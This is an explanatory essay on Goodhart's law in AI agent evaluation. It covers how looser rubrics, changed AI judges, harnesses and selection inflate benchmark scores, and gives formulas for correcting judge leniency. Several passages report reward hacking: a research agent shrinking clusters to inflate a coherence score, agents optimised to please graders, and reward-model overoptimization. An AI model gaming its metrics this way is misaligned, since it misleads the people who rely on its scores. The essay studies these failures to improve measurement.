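# Goodhart's law in evaluation design: how looser rubrics and changed judges raise scores without better agents

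## What an agent's score is made of, and what Goodhart's law says

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people start using it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. People have since applied it to school tests, police statistics, university audits and, more recently, the tests developers use to score AI agents. An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it complete tasks by taking actions such as searching a database, editing a file or issuing a refund.

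An agent's score depends on the marking as well as the agent. Suppose a team tests its customer support agent every month on the same 100 tasks, and the agent passes 40 in March and 56 in April. Between the two tests, the engineers rewrote the agent's instructions and gave it a better tool for looking up orders. They also reworded some pass criteria that had seemed too strict and replaced the AI model that does the marking with a newer one. The 16-point rise could come from the agent, the marking, or both, and the agent could even have got slightly worse. The team can't tell which from the two percentages alone and would have to grade stored attempts again to find out.

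### From a task to a score

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* outlines a test in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. The task is the customer's request and the initial contents of the shop's database. The harness is the software, tools and settings under which the agent runs. It passes the customer's messages to the agent (a second AI model often plays the customer), carries out the agent's tool calls and keeps the log. The boundary between agent and harness is partly a matter of convention. A company that sells its own software wrapped around a model will count that wrapper as part of the agent, but in a public benchmark that runs every model in the same wrapper, the wrapper counts as part of the harness.

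Anthropic divides the record of an agent's run into the transcript, which includes the agent's messages and tool calls, and the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. The two can conflict. For example, a booking agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked when there is no reservation in the database.

Grading requires a rubric, the written list of criteria, weights and pass thresholds that defines success. For the refund, the criteria might require the agent to show empathy, explain the resolution clearly, verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100 dollars, send a confirmation and finish within ten turns. A judge, either a person or an AI model, applies the rubric to the run record and gives a verdict, which is a pass, a fail or a number. If a program can check a criterion, such as the size of the refund, a few lines of code can serve as the judge. A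 combining rule then turns the verdicts into a score. The rubric, judge and combining rule together make up the grader.

Suppose the agent takes twelve turns but meets the other five criteria. The attempt fails if every criterion must pass, but it passes with 83% if the criteria carry equal weight and the threshold is 80%. With the same weights and threshold, an agent that keeps to ten turns but never verifies the customer's identity also passes with 83%, unless the team has made the identity check a blocker, which is a criterion that fails the whole attempt if it isn't met.

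The combining rule matters just as much across repeated attempts. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task. It has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row and about a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³) of succeeding at least once in three tries. A team could truthfully report 42%, 75% or 98% for the same agent, depending on whether it cares about consistency, the average attempt or a single success.

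In symbols, with A for the agent, T for the task, H for the harness, R for the rubric, J for the judge and C for the combining rule:

run record: r = run(A, T, H)

verdict: v = J(R, r)

score: S = C(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ)

The team wants to learn about A, but it observes S, and a change in any of the other letters can change S even when A stays the same. The run record r also varies by chance, because a model rarely does exactly the same thing twice, so S varies a little even when nothing has been changed. Changes in the other letters can have a very large effect. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, and then 95% after staff repaired faults in the tasks and the grading and moved the model to a less restrictive harness. The higher score may well be the fairer one, but the model was the same throughout, so the 53-point rise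 came from the changes to the test and its settings.

The step from r to v deserves the most attention. The verdict is a decision about what the facts in the run record count as, and someone else can make that decision again later without rerunning the agent. The evaluation organisation METR did this with stored attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a test built from 500 real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. An attempt passes if the agent's code change makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the others. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code), four active maintainers of three of those projects reviewed code changes from five AI models, along with the original human fixes. They would have rejected many of the changes that had passed. The sample is modest, with four reviewers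 covering 95 of the 500 problems, but they reviewed the same code that the tests had passed, so the difference lies entirely in the grading.

Verdicts can also be too harsh. Anthropic says that in an airline-booking test, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did, but the grader marked its solution as a failure.

### What moves a score besides the agent and the grader

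The harness alone can shift a score by about as much as the support team's whole gain. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares SWE-bench Verified results for the same model under different scaffolds, its word for the software that operates the model and supplies its tools. Switching scaffolds changed the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives these differences as percentage points, with scores from roughly 55% to 72% across three scaffolds.

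Smaller choices in how a test is run can also change scores. When OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of infrastructure trouble. The effect of such an omission depends on which problems are left out, but 334 passes, for example, would be 70.0% of 477 and 66.8% of 500. Epoch AI's version of the test uses 484 problems, and according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. Its results from January and March 2026 therefore come from different harnesses, though they carry the same benchmark name.

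A model's score can even depend on which company hosts it. Outside companies host many open models, and Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same models through different hosts. Some hosts refused requests when traffic was heavy, and others cut answers short. In this experiment, Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after retries, though in its regular evaluations it tries to clear such errors before reporting a score. According to The Decoder, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on a science test through some hosts and below 40% through others. The lower scores partly reflect problems with the hosts.

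Some differences, though, are just noise. Epoch AI varied the prompt wording and the randomness setting for one model on that science test, GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions. The averages ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that was not statistically significant. A score near 77% from a single pass over the 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so two runs can easily differ by 6 points by chance. The support team has only 100 tasks, so the standard error of each monthly score is closer to 5 points.

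### Where the law comes from

In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by targeting the quantity of money in the economy. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had until then moved most steadily with national income. Britain adopted its new approach in 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". By 1975 many of the old statistical relationships had broken down. In a later first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart wrote that an oil shock and a property crash would have upset some of them anyway, but that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets.

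Goodhart based his remark on that comparison between chosen and unchosen measures. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and was surprised when social scientists took it seriously. He was describing a tendency, based on evidence from a few countries in a turbulent decade, and didn't specify how quickly a measure decays or how much pressure it takes for the decay to start.

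The American psychologist Donald Campbell had been working on a similar idea. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) grew out of a paper for a conference in Hungary in May 1974, a year before Goodhart's Sydney remark. Campbell's law concerns social indicators, such as crime rates and test results. The more a society uses an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The last part goes beyond Goodhart's law because it covers damage to the work itself as well as to the numbers that measure it.

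Campbell called the evidence "predominantly anecdotal". One anecdote in the reprint, Campbell (2011), comes from Texarkana, where a school experiment paid outside contractors according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. They defended this by saying that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, and they had delivered it. Campbell held that achievement tests may be valuable indicators of what pupils know under normal teaching, but that they lose that value when the scores become the goal of the teaching.

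The most widely quoted wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), on the audit of British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A year earlier, in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996), Hoskin had put it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern's version is easier to remember than Goodhart's 1975 original, but it is also a stronger claim, since a regularity that tends to collapse may hold for a while, or in part. The original is more useful for work on agents because it describes a relationship. A test score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality one cares about, and pressure weakens the relationship between the two.

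### When a score becomes a target

A score that nobody acts on is like the Chicago census in Campbell's paper. People trusted the census more than the city's vote counts, even though the voting had far more safeguards. Campbell thought they were right to, because jobs, money and power had long depended on the votes, while very little had depended on the census.

AI developers use scores most visibly to promote new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recounts how SWE-bench Verified became a standard figure in launch announcements. Scores also help developers decide whether a new version is good enough and safe enough to release. OpenAI describes tracking this kind of coding ability as an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from advanced models. In safety decisions, the pressure may be toward lower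 scores, since a developer that wants to release a model has reason to welcome a low score on a dangerous ability.

Training applies the pressure most directly. In reinforcement learning, a developer turns the grader's verdict into a reward, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned it over a very large number of attempts. This happens whether or not anyone intends to target the score. A team can also make a score a target without training, by checking it every week and keeping the changes that raise it. Anthropic recommends tests partly because they give a team "a clear hill to climb".

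### Changing the agent, or changing the measure

Once a score is a target, it can rise without any gain in quality, either because somebody fits the agent to the measure or because somebody changes the measure in the agent's favour. Both problems had already appeared in monetary policy. *Goodhart's law* notes that people under a target adjust their behaviour to meet it, and that the authorities who set the target want to be seen to hit it and may look away when those they regulate manipulate the result.

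Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, modelled how people respond to scoring formulas like those lenders use. A statistician fits a formula to past data that nobody has manipulated, then publishes it. The people being scored can then shift their inputs, at a cost, to get a better prediction. If the formula gives an input the weight β, and shifting that input by an amount a costs ca²/2, the most profitable shift is β/c, which raises the prediction by β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 4, everyone shifts the input by half a unit and the predicted result rises by one, while the real result stays the same. A larger weight leads to more manipulation, and the error grows with the square of the weight. The statistician can anticipate this and restore accuracy by subtracting one from every prediction. People then still pay to manipulate the input, although they gain nothing,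 because anyone who stopped would score below their true level.

The Texarkana contractors also belong on this side, because the pupils changed while the test stayed the same. Campbell's example of the other side is the American police. During President Nixon's crackdown on crime, official crime rates improved largely because police departments recorded fewer crimes and moved others into less serious categories. Reclassifying a theft doesn't change what happened, so the equivalent in agent testing is a new verdict on the same run record.

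Regrading stored attempts can help a team tell whether the grading or the agent changed. If the team loosened its rubric or swapped its judge, April's grader will pass some of March's attempts that March's grader failed. If training has taught the agent to please the grader, the new attempts will differ from the old ones, and an unchanged grader will pass more of them. A changed harness is also a change in measurement conditions, but regrading the old run records will not reveal it because it affects only the new ones.

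Neither route requires bad intent. Anthropic warns that a test which only checks whether an agent searches the web when it should may yield an agent that searches for almost everything. An engineer could produce such an agent just by keeping each version that scored higher. The measure can also change for good reasons. The support team's old criteria may have been too strict, and a newer model is a natural choice of judge. Each of those changes could pass a careful review, and the April score would still not be comparable with the March one.

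## Why choosing by a score weakens the score

Teams test agents to choose between them. The support team might compare 20 sets of instructions, keep the one with the highest score and start the next round from there. Choosing this way makes the winning score misleading even if nobody trains the agent on the test or tries to cheat. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four variants of the law, each with a different cause.

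### The four variants

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some ordinary noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for favourable noise. If the support team keeps the top scorer of 20 versions, that version is probably fairly good but also lucky.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose the agent's replies normally run 50 to 200 words, and the longer ones tend to explain more and to pass the judge. Repeated selection for passes could then produce 1,000-word replies that customers don't finish. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes: the proxy may be a simplification that fit only the cases people had seen, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point. For example, wind-speed readings can come out too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for.

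Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention weakens the link between a measure and its goal. An agent that has issued a refund usually sends a confirmation, so a judge can treat the confirmation as evidence of the refund. If the team then instructs the agent to send a confirmation every time, more attempts pass, but the confirmation is no longer evidence of a refund. Here the team has intervened on a step between the goal and the measure. People can also intervene on a shared cause. For instance, a teacher who drills general test-taking skills may make pupils' results on one test a weaker guide to their results on another. The most direct intervention is metric manipulation, in which someone sets the measure itself. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades without improving what they know. A team that rewrites its rubric until failed attempts pass is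 doing much the same, unless the rewrite corrects a mistake.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. A company that sells support agents can find out which benchmark its buyers consult and fit its product to that benchmark. Sometimes the people who measure create the other party's goal by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a supposed episode in colonial India when the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Training an agent on a grader's verdicts creates a similar incentive.

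The same act can fall under different variants of Goodhart's law, depending on who relies on the measure. A teacher changing grades is a case of causal Goodhart if the teacher uses the grades, and of adversarial Goodhart if the school authorities do. Likewise, a team that loosens its rubric may mislead only itself, or also the managers and customers who read the score.

The post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional one doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit. Goodhart was describing regularities that held until the authorities put pressure on them, whereas regressional error is present from the start and selection only exposes it. But regressional error is the easiest variant to quantify.

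### The lucky part of a high score

Write a version's score as S = Q + E, where Q is its true quality and E is error. Suppose Q varies between versions with mean μ and variance τ², and E is independent of Q, with mean zero and variance σ². If both follow normal distributions, then among versions that score s:

expected quality = μ + (s − μ) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

expected error = (s − μ) × σ² / (τ² + σ²)

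The two add up to s. A version can score well above average through quality, luck or both, and the formulas divide its lead between quality and luck in proportion to their variances. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove this result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and use it to interpret an experiment described below.

The support team's scores have a standard error of about 5 points. If the true pass rates of its versions also vary, with a standard deviation of 5 points around a mean of 40%, then a version that scores 52% has an expected true pass rate of 46%. The team should expect it to score about 46% on fresh attempts, and that 6-point fall would not mean the agent had got worse.

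Under these assumptions, a higher score always goes with higher expected quality, so the top scorer is still the best choice, though its score is too high. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest form to beat and recommends "just use Bayes", which here means pulling each score back towards the average with the formula above. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure avoids the effect. These positions are compatible because a team can't prevent the error but can subtract its expected amount if it knows the two variances.

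The correction also depends on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose a fault in the harness marks every task as passed for one version in 100. Among 1,000 versions, about ten would score 100%, and those ten would be no better than average. A team that picked a version scoring 55% would probably do better than one that picked a top scorer.

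### Choosing among graders

The same arithmetic applies when a team chooses a grader. Suppose the support team scores the same run records with k versions of the rubric or the judge's prompt. The versions are equally lenient on average, but their scores differ by noise with a standard deviation of 3 points because each wording credits different borderline attempts. If the team keeps the version with the highest score, the expected gain is 3 points times the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution.

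| Versions tried (k) | Expected largest of k standard normal draws | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 |

Most of the gain comes early, since for large k the largest draw grows only about as fast as √(2 ln k). A team could try ten wordings in an afternoon and gain 4.6 points, more than a quarter of the support team's 16-point rise.

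The calculation assumes that the scores are independent and normally distributed, with the same mean. The scores from ten rewordings of the same sentence probably aren't independent. If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the gain is multiplied by √0.5, which reduces it to about 3.3 points for ten versions. The normal approximation is reasonable for scores near 50% but fails near 100%, since an agent that scores 97% can't gain 4.6 points.

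Equal means are the least realistic assumption, because some wordings are more lenient than others. Suppose the versions' true leniency varies with a standard deviation of 4 points, on top of the 3 points of noise. The total standard deviation is then 5, and the best of ten adds about 7.7 points. If we replace quality with leniency in the formula for expected quality, about 4.9 of those points come from leniency and will remain when the team grades new attempts, while the 2.8 or so that come from luck will disappear. Even the points from luck may last for a while if the team reuses the same 100 tasks every month, because a wording that gave credit to borderline attempts in March may also give credit to similar attempts in April.

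### When a careful team revises its grader

Few teams would openly keep whichever grader gave the highest score. They are more likely to read some verdicts and keep the changes that seem right. One can still argue that such a team is an optimiser, and that its choices push the score up:

1. The team sees scores before it fixes the grader.
2. It keeps the changes that look right.
3. Changes that raise the score look right more often than changes that lower it.
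4. Therefore, over repeated revisions, the grader drifts upward.

Premise 1 holds whenever a team develops its rubric by grading real attempts, which is a sensible way to find gaps in the rubric. It doesn't hold if the team finalizes the grader before the runs. Hiding the total score from the people who revise the rubric is only a partial safeguard, because anyone who overturns a failing verdict knows that this will raise the score.

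Premise 2 describes what a conscientious reviewer should do anyway. It causes a problem only if some changes look right but aren't. If the reviewers checked every verdict and made no mistakes, scores could still rise, but only because the grader had been too harsh. For example, Anthropic's repairs to the grading of CORE-Bench raised the score, but that alone does not show that they inflated it.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, a claim about people that could be false for a given team. It is plausible for a team that believes in its agent, because such a team will be surprised by a low score and read the failures, but will have less reason to read the passes after a high score. Teams do sometimes make a measure stricter, though. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), a research agent had to sort items into a hierarchy of clusters and was scored on how coherent the clusters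 were. It found that it could raise the score by making ever smaller clusters, until the deeper levels held single items and the hierarchy was useless. The researchers then limited the number of levels and added a usability test. None of the 15 later runs met all three usability criteria.

These researchers could see that the output was useless, so the false success was hard to miss. A support team that reads only failed attempts would not see the false successes. Premise 3 reverses when a developer hopes for a low score, as in tests of dangerous abilities. The more general argument is that a grader drifts towards the result its revisers expect or want.

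The score can become too high even when every changed verdict is a correction. Suppose 42 of the support agent's 100 attempts are good. The grader passes 34 of these and wrongly fails 8, and it also wrongly passes 6 of the 58 bad attempts. The score is 40%, close to the truth because the errors nearly cancel. The team then reads the 60 failed attempts, finds the 8 good ones and rewords the rubric so that these pass and no other verdict changes. The grader now makes 6 errors instead of 14, but the score rises to 48%, going from 2 points too low to 6 points too high.

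In general:

score = good attempts − false negatives + false positives

A team that checks only failed attempts for grading errors removes the false negatives but leaves the false positives. If it had also read the 40 passed attempts and corrected the errors there, the score would have been 42%. Checking only the failures is enough to make the score drift upward, even without premise 3, because the team never considers changes that would lower it.

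### How far a learned judge can be pushed

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a language model is optimised against a fixed judge. They studied reward models, which are AI models trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Because human labels are expensive, the researchers treated the preferences of one large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used those labels to train and check smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised a language model against each proxy using two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores serve as rewards for training the language model.

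As optimisation continued, the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy's own score went on rising. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score R then follows these formulas:

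best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak has a height of 1.25 and occurs when the proxy is used to pick from about 1,400 answers. Picking from 10 answers gives 0.90, and picking from 60,000 gives 1.16. Most of the benefit therefore comes early, and the later decline is gradual. The researchers proposed their best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

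Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality held up under more optimisation. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the falling part of the curve mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the kind of regressional error in the formulas above can't make quality fall as the proxy score rises. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart because their models, GPT-3 models from 2022, were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately. Current agents are far more capable. The set-up also leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want.

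*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, so long answers alone do not explain the decline.

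*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of preference data. Using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the paper found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. It likens the process to using noisy comparisons to pick the largest of many normal draws, which is close to the best-of-k calculation for graders. Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the limit slowly. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons doubles ln M, which raises the limit by only about 40%. For a team with an AI judge, this implies that a few hundred human labels can support only a modest amount of selection by the judge's verdicts.

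There is less evidence on systems tuned to a single AI judge. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which covers search engines, predicts that systems tuned to one AI evaluator will score well with it and do worse on other measures. The prediction draws on industry experience, in which systems tuned to a single older metric sometimes did worse with real users.

### Rankings that survived heavy reuse

Research on image recognition suggests that a benchmark can remain useful even after researchers have spent years choosing models by their scores on it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images on which researchers had competed for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then retested models from the whole period. Accuracy fell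 by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models barely changed.

The pattern of the drops in accuracy also counts against overfitting. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, so the newer, more accurate models lost less. Overfitting should have made them lose more accuracy, because they had been through more rounds of selection on the old test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, though they could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowered every model's score by a similar amount.

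In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2025) draws on such results to examine why benchmarks have driven progress despite critics' objections, including the one from Goodhart's law. In a companion article with the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts the objections but points out that rankings replicate far better than absolute scores. For example, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything except size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

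This is good evidence that people can choose by a fixed test for years and still learn which model is better, but much weaker evidence that they can do so when the grader changes. Recht and colleagues compared models on the same images, so a harder set lowered every score without changing the order. The support team compares March's agent under one grader with April's agent under another. In the ImageNet results, for example, ResNet-152 scored 67.0% on the new images, and the weaker VGG-19 scored 74.2% on the old ones. Someone who tested ResNet-152 on the new set and then VGG-19 on the old set would have recorded a 7-point improvement while moving to a worse model.

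Small choices in building the test can cause shifts of that size. Recht and colleagues asked paid online workers to select the images that belonged to each class, then built three test sets from the same pool using different rules for how many workers had to agree. All three sets had correct labels. Compared with the original test, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points under one rule and by 3.2 under another, and rose by 2.1 under the rule that took the images with the most agreement. This 14-point range was about as wide as the gap between the best and worst neural networks they tested, excluding AlexNet from 2012 and a few models of similar accuracy. The rules affected which images were in the test, not how answers were graded, so they are only an analogue of a changed grader.

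Recht and colleagues suggest that reusing the test for years did so little damage to it because researchers may have drawn only limited information from it, and because the models they could realistically build may have been too similar to exploit its quirks. Neither limit applies in the same way to people who edit a grader. Rewording one criterion can flip dozens of verdicts, and a rubric that passes everything gives any agent 100%.

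Hardt gives several reasons why rankings may be less stable for agents than they were for image classifiers. Developers often don't know which models have already seen material like the test, adding a weak model can change the order on benchmarks that combine many tasks, and AI judges favour their own output. The journalist John Pavlus sums up Hardt's view of AI benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

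The choice of tasks can also affect which model ranks first. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a robotics benchmark with 42 simulated tasks, because it did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, though it did poorly on precise movements. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, a couple more tasks requiring precise movements might have put another model first.

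The tests also differ in size. ImageNet's new test set had 10,000 images, which kept chance variation to about 1 point either way. Varoquaux's *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck* describes problems in smaller medical-imaging contests. In one, on diagnosing autism from brain scans, analysts overfitted the public test data. In another, on schizophrenia, the test had only 120 cases and the improvements were smaller than the noise. The support team's test, with 100 tasks, is much closer in size to the schizophrenia test than to ImageNet's.

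Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use. A stable ranking is enough for a team choosing between two agents under the same grader, but a team that plans to release its agent once it passes 60% of tasks depends on the absolute score. Absolute scores fell on the fresh ImageNet data, and a change of grader can move them directly.

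## What makes a judge lenient

A judge's leniency is measured by its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of bad attempts that it passes. Suppose people who know the task decide that 60 of the support agent's 100 attempts were bad. If the judge passes 18 of those 60, its FPR is 30%. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of good attempts that the judge passes. If it passes 39 of the 40 good attempts, its TPR is about 98%.

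Human labellers and the judge have to apply the same rubric, or comparing them will confuse leniency with a low standard. If the rubric only asks for "a confirmation" and the agent sends one that names the wrong order, a judge that passes it has applied the rubric correctly, and the fault lies in the rubric. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on agents that operate computers, and told the judges to follow the same rule as its human labellers, who failed any answer that the agent had not obtained or checked through the computer, even a correct one. Without that rule in its instructions, a judge that accepted a lucky guess would have looked lenient when it was only applying a different standard.

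Inconsistency, where a judge gives different verdicts on the same run record, is a separate problem from leniency, since the most lenient possible judge, one that passes every run, is perfectly consistent. When Sun and colleagues reran a judge on the same input with some randomness in its output, 6–9% of verdicts changed but overall accuracy stayed stable.

A judge is biased when its error rate differs between kinds of work. For example, a judge might pass 10% of short bad replies and 50% of long bad replies. If half the bad replies are long, its overall false positive rate (FPR) is 30%, the same as that of a judge that passes 30% of bad replies at any length. But the biased judge's FPR will rise if the agent starts writing longer replies. A judge can also favour an author, by passing a larger share of one model's bad work than another's.

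### From error rates to a score

Let p be the true success rate, the share of attempts that are good. The judge passes a share TPR of the good attempts and a share FPR of the bad ones, so:

observed pass rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

If an agent has p = 40%, a careful judge with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10% gives it a score of 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 44%. A lenient judge with a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 30% gives it a score of 0.40 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 57.2%. The agent is the same, so the 13.2-point difference comes entirely from the judge, and it would account for most of the support team's 16-point rise.

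| True success rate | Careful judge reports | Lenient judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | 36.8% |
| 40% | 44.0% | 57.2% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 64.0% |
| 70% | 69.5% | 77.6% |
| 95% | 90.8% | 94.6% |

A lenient judge inflates the scores of weak agents most, because they produce more bad work for it to pass. It adds 26.8 points to the score of the agent that succeeds 10% of the time and 7.6 points to that of the agent that succeeds 70% of the time. For very strong agents the score is too low, because there is little bad work to pass and the judge still fails some good work. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the observed rate is too high when the true success rate p is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR) and too low when p is above it. That threshold is 67% for the careful judge and 94% for the lenient one.

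Leniency also shrinks the measured gain when an agent improves. Rearranging the formula gives FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), so each extra point of true success adds TPR − FPR points to the score. When the agent improves from 40% to 50%, its score rises by 8.5 points under the careful judge and 6.8 under the lenient one. The smaller gain is harder to detect because chance still moves a score on 100 tasks by about 5 points.

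*Judging the Judges* (2024) models a judge as deciding correctly on some attempts and guessing on the rest, with a fixed chance of guessing "pass". Under this model, the lenient judge decides correctly on 68% of attempts and guesses on the other 32%, and about 94% of those guesses are passes. The score it gives an agent is therefore a weighted average of the agent's true pass rate and 94%. This raises almost every agent's score and brings the scores closer together.

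### How lenient the judges are

These error rates are realistic. Sun and colleagues tested 27 AI judges on 1,019 runs in which agents worked on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. The table gives the error rates of five of the judges and applies them to a hypothetical agent with a true success rate of 40%.

| Judge | TPR | FPR | Reported score at a true 40% | A true 10-point gain shows as |
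|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 11.1% | 43.1% | 8.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 12.8% | 40.0% | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.5% | 26.0% | 53.8% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 31.0% | 57.3% | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 53.7% | 72.1% | 4.6 |

In 100 attempts, Claude Haiku 4.5 would wrongly fail about eight and wrongly pass about eight, so it would report the correct score only because these errors cancel. It would still understate a real gain as much as the lenient judge does.

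Wrong passes outnumbered wrong failures by three to one across all 27 judges and by about two to one among the strongest. The study dates from July 2026, so it leaves out the strongest current models.

Judges did much worse on feedback for student programmers. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote comments on 366 faulty Python programs and then judged one another's comments. Compared with human labels for six of the models, most judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments but typically caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. If a judge passes 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones, a true 10-point gain in the share of valid comments would show as about 2 points. Overall accuracy hid the problem because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge could pass everything and still agree with the human labels more than 90% of the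 time.

### Correcting the score

A team that knows its judge's error rates can solve the formula for p:

p = (observed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the lenient judge, (57.2 − 30) / (98 − 30) gives 40%. Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges. They estimate the two error rates from a calibration set, a collection of attempts that both people and the judge have graded, and add a confidence interval that allows for errors in those estimates as well as for chance in the test itself. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected score is:

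[ s(1 − s)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here, s is the observed pass rate, n is the number of test attempts, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good attempts in the calibration set. The division at the end makes the correction unstable when the judge barely distinguishes good attempts from bad ones. With few labels or few tasks, the corrected score can fall below 0% or above 100%. For example, if the lenient judge happened to pass only 25% of attempts, the formula would give −7%.

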